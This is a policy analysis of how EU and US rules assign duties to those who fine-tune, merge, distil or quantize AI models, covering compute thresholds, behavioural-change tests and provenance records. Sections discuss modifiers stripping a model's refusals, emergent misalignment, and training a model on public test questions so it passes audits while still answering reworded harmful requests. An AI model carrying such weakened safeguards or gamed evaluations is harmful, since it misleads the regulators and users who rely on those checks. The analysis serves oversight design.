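The final guidelines omit this condition from their section on modifiers without explaining why. In the annex, however, the European Commission still counts the compute used to produce reused weights toward a new model's cumulative total. The modified model of $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP therefore seems to belong in the systemic-risk class. Yet its modifier, at 31%, does not meet the criterion for being a provider, and the first developer's duties cover only its own development of the model. A model could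 thus be in the class without anyone clearly owing the duties that go with it.

The Commission could close the gap by treating a move into the systemic-risk class as a significant change in systemic risk. The modifier would then be a provider regardless of how its compute compared with that used to train the original model. This reading seems sensible because the one-third criterion is only indicative, but a modifier can't be sure in advance that the Commission will adopt it.

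The gap is narrow for a single modifier, because anyone who starts from a base model below $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ has to add more than a third of its compute to reach the $10^{25}$ limit, and so becomes a provider anyway. Several modifiers in a row can cross the limit from a much smaller base model without any of them adding more than a third, which is the case Hacker and Holweg had in mind.

### Counting shared training once

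Compute is harder to add up when models are merged. Suppose two companies each fine-tune the same base model, which was trained with $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, using $10^{23}$ each, and someone merges the results. Adding the two parents' totals gives $1.22 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the limit. Counting the shared base once gives $6.2 \times 10^{24}$. The second figure is better because only one large training run took place. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends counting this way. The annex does not specify whether a shared base counts once.

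For some other models built from existing weights, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest part. One example is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. If a developer assembled one from ten models of $10^{25}$ FLOP each, they would count $10^{25}$ rather than the sum, $10^{26}$. They argue that the combination mostly uses abilities the parts already had, but concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's annex counts the compute of every part, which is stricter but harder to evade.

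### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this total includes both the initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. A company that trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and later uses another $2 \times 10^{25}$ to fine-tune it has therefore made a frontier model.

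The result is less certain if a second company adds the $2 \times 10^{25}$. SB 53 counts the modifications that a developer applies to an earlier model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the limit. The second company could argue that it used only a fifth of that amount. The state could reply that the original training run counts toward the total no matter who carried it out. The definition does not mention distillation.

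The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, even if its own training used far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The June clause therefore shows how a legislature might deal with distillation, but it is not a reliable guide to what New York now requires.

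California had earlier tried a different approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the bill would have covered a model if its developer trained it with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million, or if someone fine-tuned such a model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at a cost above $10 million.

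The fine-tuning limit was a fixed amount of compute, not a fraction of the original compute or a total across the chain. It equaled 30% of the original compute for a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, but only 6% for one trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$. Because the limit applied only to models that were already covered, a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations would apparently have remained uncovered after another $2 \times 10^{25}$ of fine-tuning brought the total to $1.1 \times 10^{26}$.

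The bill called the results of smaller changes "covered model derivatives", a term that also included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A California Assembly analysis of one version of the bill lists removing safeguards among the post-training modifications the bill defined, so the drafters knew that a change could matter without using much compute.

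The class also included fine-tuned copies below $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but, as Pistillo and Villalobos report the text, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this wording would have excluded nearly every fine-tune on Hugging Face while including compressed copies, which was probably a drafting mistake. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks.

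### Leaving out small amounts of fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a change to a different American rule, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They argue against counting all fine-tuning compute, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and is often meant to make a model follow instructions or behave well. They would count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, either in one round or over several combined.

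If a model was trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, fine-tuning it with another $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, or 13% of the original compute, would not count. The legal total would stay at $9 \times 10^{25}$ even though the real total was above the limit. Fine-tuning with $1.4 \times 10^{25}$, or 16%, would count in full and bring the legal total to $1.04 \times 10^{26}$.

The 15% comes from data in the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study from DeepMind of how a language model's loss falls as its training compute grows. In the fit that Pistillo and Villalobos use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They put the random variation in loss at about 1%, and so treat a 2% fall as the smallest improvement that is unlikely to be chance. The compute needed for that is

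$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

times the original, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This is a reasonable estimate of when more general training produces a detectable improvement. It is weaker evidence for their further claim that the line separates ordinary fine-tuning from training that creates new capabilities. The evidence covers average performance at predicting text in models trained from scratch, whereas a modifier usually picks training data for a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on other tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematical reasoning test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% of the original compute.

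Measuring compute is a problem for these tests too. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on hardware differed from those based on parameters and tokens by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a modifier could fall on either side of the 15% threshold depending on the method.

A good defence of the rule is that it applies to fine-tuning in aggregate, so the compute it leaves out can never exceed 15% of the original compute. An omission of that size hardly matters for a limit meant to identify the very largest models, but it matters a great deal if regulators also expect the rule to catch dangerous changes to smaller ones.

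### Correcting the total for reused models

Adding up compute can also make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that learns from an existing one needs less compute than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put this saving at up to tenfold for distillation and related methods. To correct for it, they propose lowering the limit for such models from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ in the United States and from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ in the EU.

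Their evidence varies in quality. In one experiment, a game-playing agent that learned from several teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter language model that learned from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But some of the other figures compare only the student's size with the teacher's, and a smaller student may be less capable. In their comparison of distilled and ordinary language models at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Correcting the EU limit by that factor would lower it to $4 \times 10^{24}$. A tenfold correction would lower it to $10^{24}$ and cover many students that had saved much less compute than that.

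A smaller correction has been suggested for model expansion, in which a developer adds new, untrained weights to an existing model and continues training. Studies report compute savings of 20% to 76%. A modifier could use this method to turn a mid-sized open model into a larger one, so any test that adds up compute over the chain should account for it.

### Whether a student should carry its teacher's compute

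A correction still leaves the compute used to train the teacher out of the total. Including it can change the student's legal class. Suppose that 300 billion of the 5 trillion tokens used to train the earlier 3-billion-parameter student came from a closed model with 400 billion parameters. The closed model's owner had trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

| Compute included | Total (FLOP) | Position under the EU's levels |
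|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | $9 \times 10^{22}$ | just below the general-purpose level |
| Also producing the teacher's answers | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | general-purpose, below the systemic-risk level |
| Also training the teacher | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | more than three times the systemic-risk level |

The best argument for including the teacher is that a laboratory could otherwise train a model above the limit, never release it, and distil it into a product below the limit. The product would get much of its ability from a training run that the law was meant to cover. Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe this manoeuvre, therefore suggest regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the limit, as an alternative to the tenfold correction. On the lower threshold for general-purpose models, Hacker and Holweg similarly think that a model distilled from one above the threshold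 should be presumed to have the same generality and capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

The argument against counting the teacher's training compute is that nobody can work out how much of that training reached the student. Erben and colleagues add that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains text written by models, let alone which models wrote it. If the teacher does not change during distillation, they would count only the compute it uses to guide the student, but they list distillation among the questions that need more work. The Commission also leaves out the teacher's training, and it does not count the compute used to produce the teacher's answers if those answers are publicly accessible. A distiller close to the limit might therefore lower its total by publishing its training data.

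Adding all of the teacher's training compute to a student's total would overstate what most students can do. A student with 3 billion parameters will not match a teacher with 400 billion on every task, and a thousand students would each have the same $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP added to their totals. If a student had several teachers, its total would grow with each one, even if most of them had contributed almost nothing.

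Hacker and Holweg's presumption is the better answer. It treats a powerful teacher as a reason to suspect that the student is powerful too, and lets the student's developer disprove this by testing. But it works only if the regulator knows which model was the teacher. If a laboratory distilled a closed model in secret, as S did with T's model, the presumption could not apply until the laboratory admitted it.

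## Tests that measure how much behaviour changed

A regulator could also assign responsibility based on what a modification did to the model, rather than how much compute the modifier used. A *behavioural-change test* makes a modifier responsible when the model's measured behaviour or risk has changed by more than a set amount. Someone measures the change by running the same evaluations on the model before and after the modification.

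*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out how such tests could work under the AI Act. Its main example is a provider that updates its own model, so the framework, unlike the one-third rule, does not depend on who makes the change. The study proposes comparing either the capability profiles or the individual answers of the original and modified models. Where that is too much work, a regulator could predict the change from something easier to measure, such as the amount of training data.

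### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of numbers that describes how well a model copes with tasks of increasing difficulty. The framework uses four broad cognitive domains, with one number for each. If $C_o$ is the original model's profile, $C_a$ the altered model's and $n$ the number of domains, two ways to measure the distance between them are

$$d_1(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}| \qquad d_\infty(C_o, C_a) = \max_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

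The L1 distance, $d_1$, adds up the changes in all the domains. The L-infinity distance, $d_\infty$, is the largest single change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it takes every domain into account and because successive changes add up. Suppose one modifier raises a model's level in one domain by 0.3, and the next raises its level in another domain by 0.4. The L1 distance between the first and last models is 0.7, the sum of the two steps. The L-infinity distance is 0.4, and the straight-line distance is 0.5. But L1 distances add up only if no modifier reverses an earlier change. If the second modifier had instead lowered the model's level in the first domain by 0.3, the distance between the first and last models would be zero, although each modifier had moved the model by 0.3.

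### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. To detect this, the framework borrows a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed it to measure how far two models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions:

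$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed agreement, meaning the chance that the models pick the same option if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over all the questions. The other term, $c_{exp}$, is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by luck:

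$$c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2)}{m - 1}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $m$ is the number of options per question. Subtracting this term matters because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions.

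Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 74 questions and choose the same wrong option on another 8. If testers count each chosen answer as having probability 1, the observed agreement is 0.82. The expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + (0.2 \times 0.2)/3 \approx 0.653$, which gives

$$\kappa_p \approx \frac{0.82 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} \approx 0.48$$

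A value of 1 would mean full agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. The two models have identical scores, but 18 of the 100 answers changed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest calling the altered model new when CAPA falls below a fixed threshold. If testers use the full probabilities, this rule could label even an untouched copy of an unsure model as new. For example, if a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three others 0.1 on every question, its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. This case is extreme, because real models are more confident in some answers than others, but a real model's copy could still fall below the threshold. Testers could avoid the problem by first measuring how well the original agrees with itself.

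Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to the other measure. The AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, so they think a broad measure fits better. Regulators could also reuse the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and profiles depend less on which questions the testers choose. They accept that a profile will miss a modification that only makes a model better at a few specific tasks.

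### Predicting the change from data or compute

Direct testing takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are easily measured features of a modification that might predict its effect. The candidates are its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and its "strength", such as how far the weights moved. Not all of them apply to every modification, and for quantization they list only strength. Their list, which they describe as incomplete, does not include merging.

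A proxy is useful only if it has been shown to predict behaviour, and the framework includes a proposed experiment to test this. A regulator would pick one method, such as fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, systematically vary the amount of data and other settings, and apply each version to several models. It would then compare the models' capability profiles before and after. If, for example, the amount of data predicted the L1 distance well enough, the regulator could turn a limit on distance into a limit on data. For quantization, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest rounding GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. They did not run the experiment, and those three models are too old and small to be a good guide to current ones.

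They also warn that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Ten million tokens might be enough to erase a model's knowledge of a subject but far too few to teach it a new one. A single limit on data or compute would therefore apply equally to modifications with very different effects.

The experiment would also miss changes that the profile doesn't measure, because it scores each proxy by how well it predicts changes in the profile. For example, the number of bits per weight might predict how much general ability a model loses to rounding, but the quantization experiments showed that it predicts poorly how often the model refuses. Comparing capability profiles would not reveal this.

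### The missing threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set a threshold for how much a model must change to count as new. They regard that as a choice for policy and law, and say regulators would need data they did not have on how many models each possible threshold would cover.

This is reasonable for a technical study, but it leaves out the threshold, which would decide most cases. A regulator could get some guidance by measuring the distances between models that everybody treats as the same, such as an original and its 8-bit copies, and between models that everybody treats as different. A threshold between the two groups of distances would at least match common usage, though it might still be wrong for safety.

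### A dangerous change that broad scores miss

Suppose A's model has the following scores after B modifies it. The scores are invented, and the hazardous test is a set of requests for working attack code.

| | Original | Modified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Domain 2 | 3.40 | 3.35 | 0.05 |
| Domain 3 | 2.80 | 2.85 | 0.05 |
| Domain 4 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 0.05 |
| L1 distance | | | 0.20 |
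| L-infinity distance | | | 0.05 |
| Hazardous test | 5% | 45% | 40 points |

The profile hardly changes because attack code is a tiny part of a broad set of tests. If 50 out of 10,000 tasks involve it, a rise from 5% to 45% on those 50 adds 20 successes and raises the overall score by 0.2 percentage points. L-infinity, the largest change in any single domain, doesn't help either because attack code is not a domain of its own. Comparing individual answers on the same 10,000 tasks would show almost perfect agreement.

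Lowering the threshold enough to catch an L1 distance of 0.2 would also catch many harmless modifications. Training a model to write better Japanese, for example, would probably move it much further than that. A better solution is to give each test of a hazardous capability its own limit, outside the sum. Pacchiardi and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest using CAPA on small, task-specific benchmarks.

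Whether B's result counts against the framework depends on the test's purpose. It seems fair to call B's model the same general-purpose model as before, with one dangerous difference. But a regulator judging whether B should have tested for danger needs to know about that difference, and it helps little to know that the model is otherwise the same.

### Capability and propensity

The higher score on the hazardous test doesn't show whether B changed the model's *capability*, meaning what it can do under favourable conditions, or its *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do. If the test counts a refusal as a failure, B could raise the score from 5% to 45% by teaching the model to write attacks or merely by removing its refusals.

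Removing the refusals might not change a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge. The merging experiments had a similar result. Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from narrow fine-tuning, is also mainly a change in propensity.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile in future work. This gap is serious for disputes between modifiers, because most of the harmful changes that cheap modifications are known to cause are losses of safeguards.

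### Changes for the better and for the worse

A distance does not distinguish gains in capability from losses. If D compressed a model so heavily that its level fell by 0.5 in each of the four domains, the L1 distance would be 2.0, ten times as large as B's. A threshold of 1 would therefore make D, but not B, the provider of a new model, even though D made the model less capable.

Counting only increases in capability would fix that example but miss other harmful changes. A medical model that becomes worse at calculating doses is more dangerous, and so is any model that refuses less often. Someone has to state for each test which direction of change is harmful. That is easy for refusals of clearly dangerous requests and harder for a skill such as finding security flaws, which both attackers and defenders use.

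Hacker and Holweg would count a modification as substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. They would excuse one that reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, if the reduced risks are the most relevant to the system's purpose. Suppose B's medical fine-tune invents fewer facts and recommends safer doses, but also helps with cyberattacks. The exception could excuse B because hacking has nothing to do with the model's purpose, and the victim of an attack would find that hard to accept. The exception works better when the people who gain from the modification also bear the added risk.

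### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

The AI Act's test for modified high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants, is based on risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and the change affects either the system's compliance or the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

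CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings. That change involves no training but could alter who gets an interview.

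This definition has an advantage over compute and distance because it compares the modified system with what somebody checked and promised. It also gives the provider some control over who pays for the next assessment. As CERRE points out, if a provider describes its system and planned changes broadly, fewer later changes will require a new assessment.

A developer of a general-purpose model could try something similar by declaring that it foresees fine-tuning on up to 10 million tokens. For the declaration to be meaningful, the developer would have to show how much such fine-tuning could change the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon, and the experiments with insecure code suggest they are right.

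The definition can also apply only by analogy to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose and has never had a conformity assessment. A regulator might use the first developer's published safety tests as the baseline, but if that developer tested nothing, there would be no baseline for judging later modifications.

Article 3(23) does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. CERRE notes that even a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class could count as a substantial modification. The Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, is narrower. It treats a modified product as new only if the hazard is different or the level of risk is higher, and it treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. By analogy, D's compression would be maintenance if it left the model's refusals intact.

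Even this test can miss danger that several changes create together. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses the score to set its alarms. A planned update to the scoring is not a substantial modification, but it may make the alarms less reliable even though nobody has changed them. Similarly, D's rounding can remove a refusal only because B had already weakened it.

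In June 2026 CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE wants the guidelines to exclude routine updates, which would suit Apple and Microsoft, two of the companies that supported the series. The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for most systems that are high-risk because of their use, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product rules, according to a law firm's note, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

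### Adding a scan of likely consequences

Hacker and Holweg want to extend the idea of substantial modification to general-purpose models. They considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests show otherwise. This option follows most closely from the Act's focus on risk, but they thought it would burden small companies too heavily. They also rejected using compute alone, because small changes can have large effects. They propose a compute-and-consequence-scanning test, which combines the two approaches.

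A modifier that uses more than a third of the original compute becomes a provider, unless it has extensive evidence that nothing important changed. A modifier below that threshold must scan for risks by considering who could be affected and what could go wrong. If the scan reveals a major risk, the modifier also becomes a provider. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they would occur and how hard they are to detect.

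Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, unlike fine-tuning on hate speech. A company that trains a model on news reports about its own staff should notice that the model might falsely accuse one of them of a crime. Hacker and Holweg would also usually treat changing the weights to get around a model's refusals as a substantial modification, however little compute it takes.

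Their scan also covers changes that do not alter the weights. A model connected to an ordinary company archive would pass, but one connected to a nuclear regulator's files might not. Pacchiardi and colleagues, by contrast, do not count prompts, tools and outside documents as changes to the model.

A scan finds only the risks that somebody thinks of. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason for the scan, but finding it in a particular model requires running that model. The scan would work better if every modifier had to list a general loss of safeguards as a possible failure and check for it with a short refusal test.

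Classifying a modifier as a provider may also achieve little, because the modifier's new duties do not include testing for dangerous capabilities if the added risk is not systemic. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a new middle category, in which substantial modifiers would have to carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release. For B, that evaluation would matter more than being classified as a provider. Minor modifiers would only have to record their scan.

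### B and D under each test

The table shows whether each test would probably count the change as significant. D's rounding is measured against C's model, which D started from.

| Test | B removes the refusals on purpose | B weakens them by accident, using customer-service data | D rounds the weights to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | No | No | No |
| Distance between capability profiles | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
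| Consequence scan without testing | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Refusal rate before and after | Yes | Yes, if the drop is large enough | Depends on the rounding method |

A scan is enough to catch B when B intends the change, because the purpose of B's work is itself dangerous. When the change is accidental, only directly testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests gives the right answer. Hacker and Holweg's list of modifications includes neither quantization nor merging, so D would have to guess how the scan applies. D might reasonably expect quantization to add no new risk, since it adds no dangerous knowledge, but it sometimes weakens the model's refusals.

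### Random variation between runs

Language models usually draw their answers at random, so scores differ a little even between two runs of the same model. This variation hardly matters when a score rises from 5% to 45%. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is about 32 to 48 percentage points.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the score rises from 5% to 8% on 200 questions, the model has given 16 harmful answers instead of 10, and a difference at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if nothing had changed. Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 100 separate tests and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, an unchanged model would fail about five.

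*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing a model before and after a modification such as fine-tuning. The method looks for differences that nobody had thought to test for, and limits the expected share of false positives among those it reports. This would suit a regulator well, because the worst side effects of fine-tuning have been surprises. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) offers auditors formal tests for telling a real shift from noise, though neither paper sets a legal threshold.

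Showing that behaviour changed is also much easier than showing that it became worse. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small models, from Meta and Mistral, on 500 examples, either everyday instructions or harmful questions and answers. In both cases, the statistical test detected the change within the first pass through the data. A rule based only on whether a model's behaviour had detectably changed would therefore apply to nearly every modifier, harmless or not.

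The rule must also state who has to prove how much the harmful rate changed. If the regulator must prove that it rose by more than 10 points, B will prefer a test with 20 questions, which is too small to prove much. Requiring B to prove that the rise was less than 10 points gives B a reason to use a thousand questions. This second rule is better for tests of hazardous capabilities, because an undetected rise can do great harm and extra questions are easy to add.

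### The cost to small modifiers

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct measurement to be "moderately burdensome". Answering 10,000 questions with 500 tokens each takes about $8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP on an 8-billion-parameter model, only a sixth of what B used for fine-tuning. That is millions of times the compute D used for rounding, but one modern chip could do it in a few minutes at the speed the Commission assumes in its examples.

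Having experts judge the dangerous answers costs more. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use templates and established codes of conduct along with the scan, but would leave the firms' liability for harm unchanged. This would reduce paperwork, but a hobbyist could not use a template to find out whether the model has become dangerous.

Sharing results would help more. If A published its model's scores, B would have to test only the modified model. Thousands of people compress popular models with the same few tools, so one laboratory could test each combination of model, tool and setting for all of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators concentrate on the few methods used to make most modified models. For instance, if repeated tests showed that 8-bit copies refuse requests at least as often as the originals, a regulator could exempt 8-bit rounding.

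### What the testers fail to bring out

A model may be able to do more than it does in a test. Suppose the original model scores 5% on the hazardous-capability test with a plain prompt and 30% with the best prompt experts can find. The modified model scores 45% with a plain prompt and 50% with the best one. B's modification then accounts for 40 points if the testers use plain prompts and 20 if they use the best ones.

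A and B have opposite interests in how the models are tested. B would like experts to spend weeks testing the original and ten minutes testing the modified model, because this makes the change look small. A would like the reverse. Testing both models for the same time with the same methods helps, but it isn't a perfect remedy, because fine-tuning can make a model respond best to a particular style of prompt. The fairest comparison is probably between each model's best results for the same effort, with plain-prompt scores included because many users will never look for a better prompt.

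Extra effort might not uncover behaviour that appears only in certain settings. One of the misaligned models described earlier passed the standard questions after a repair but still misbehaved when given instructions about coding. B can test for that if it remembers what was in its own data, but D has no such clue about what to test.

### Training to the test

If the test questions are public, a modifier can train the model to refuse those questions. Five hundred examples might be enough to bring the rate of harmful answers on the test back to 5%, while the model still answered similar requests that were worded differently. Some modifiers would do this accidentally by including a public collection of refusals in their training data.

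A regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. But then B could not check the result before release, so companies would lose much of the certainty they want. A compromise is to publish a practice set and keep a similar set secret for official checks. A model that does well on the practice set and badly on the secret one has probably learned the published questions.

Secret tests need somebody trustworthy to run them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. It covers only models with systemic risk, and A's model probably isn't one.

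### Who chooses the tests and grades the answers

B is likely to choose tests of medical knowledge for a medical model and find nothing wrong. A might prefer tests on which almost any fine-tune looks like a large change, because that would turn more modifiers into providers. A public body should therefore choose at least a small set of tests for hazardous capabilities that apply whatever a model is for, and modifiers could add tests suited to their own field. The public body would also make mistakes, but it would have no stake in the dispute.

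Testers often use one language model to grade another's answers, which can also introduce bias. Goel and colleagues found that these judges favour models similar to themselves. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which needed no judge, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The preference remained across nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

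If A's own model graded both versions in a dispute with B, it might score the original too leniently and make B's change look worse than it was. Using a judge from an unrelated model family would reduce this risk. People should also check by hand a sample of the hazardous answers that decide a case, without knowing which model wrote each one.

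## Records and tests of what a model descends from

To compare a model's behaviour before and after a change, testers need to know which model was changed. In the four-party example, the victim of the cyberattack can see only D's compressed file. Tracing that file back to C, B, E and A requires *provenance*, the record or evidence of which models, data and parties a model descends from. Provenance is declared when a model's makers state its origins, and inferred when others work them out from the model itself.

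### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face gives uploaders an optional base-model field for naming a model's parent and a *model card*, a page for describing the model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. Many uploaders leave both blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, counted 1,922,385 models on the site. Uploaders had named a base model for 29.6% of them and training datasets for 7.1%. In 2025, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that more than half of the models had no card.

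The records also get worse along a chain. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards become shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. D's card, the one that users see, is therefore likely to contain less than A's. Licences also tend to change from restrictive to permissive, so if A's licence forbids cyberattacks, that condition may be missing from D's page.

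These figures mostly measure whether a field is filled in, not whether it is true. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. Knowing how many were wrong would help, because an investigator who finds a blank field will look elsewhere, but a false one can lead them to an innocent party.

### Bills of materials for AI

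Software companies often publish a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, licences, parent models and documentation. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool that collects whatever the uploader has published and scores the result out of 100 by the share of fields filled in.

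The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Even these scores are inflated, because they count fields such as a serial number, which the tool supplies itself. On average, only a fifth of the model-card fields had any content. About 73% of the lists included a licence and 39% a dataset. Every list had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 were meaningful.

A complete record of what a model descends from would need much more than its parent's name. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 13 ways in which one model or dataset can influence another. Fine-tuning, merging and quantization together count as one of these, and others include writing, filtering or grading another model's training data. The researchers traced 15 model families by hand and found 2,778 such links, some of them nine steps back. They worked mainly from technical publications,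 so their maps are smaller for developers that disclose less.

### Signing the weights

A cryptographic signature makes later changes to a file or record detectable. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a file is the one the publisher signed.

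Training changes a file's hash, so A's signature does not cover B's fine-tune. B would have to sign a new record that lists the hash of A's file as the parent. C's record would list the hashes of B's and E's files, and D's record would list the hash of C's file. With all four records, anyone could trace D's file back to A's.

But a signature shows only who made a statement, and B could sign a record that names the wrong parent. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that reduce this problem by producing the signed record during training, some of which use secure hardware to confirm the data and settings. An honest modifier can use such tools to prove what it did, but they do nothing about a modifier who trains without them, at least until signing is so common that a missing signature looks suspicious.

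### A database of modifications

The AI Act requires a public database only for high-risk systems, which holds descriptions, not the models themselves. Hacker and Holweg propose a repository of original models and a voluntary registry where modifiers would record the main features of their changed models. They hope modifiers would use the registry to share safety information and learn from one another.

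The repository's weakness is that modifiers have little reason to register their models. The legal presumption that Hacker and Holweg attach to it puts pressure only on first developers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model carefully may be glad to register it, but if B removed the refusals on purpose, B is unlikely to register the model under its own name.

A lawmaker could extend the presumption to modifiers, so that anyone who publishes a model without naming its parents would be treated as having made all of it. D would then have a strong reason to name C. Hugging Face could help by making the base-model field compulsory, and filling it in would take D about a minute. Both measures would also tempt some people to name a false parent, so someone would need a way to check the parents named.

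### Recovering a family tree from weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) posed the task of working out, from weights alone, which models descend from which. It is easier to tell that two models are related than to tell which came first, because most similarity scores are the same in both directions.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this with a third model from the same family, the witness. Think of each model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. For a pair $X$ and $Y$ and a witness $Z$, the method takes the directions from $X$ to the other two models and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

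$$C(X; Y, Z) = \frac{(Y - X) \cdot (Z - X)}{\|Y - X\| \, \|Z - X\|}$$

It then does the same from $Y$. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent, because separate fine-tunes usually move away from their parent nearly at right angles to each other. From a child, the directions to the parent and to a sibling are similar because both reverse the child's own training.

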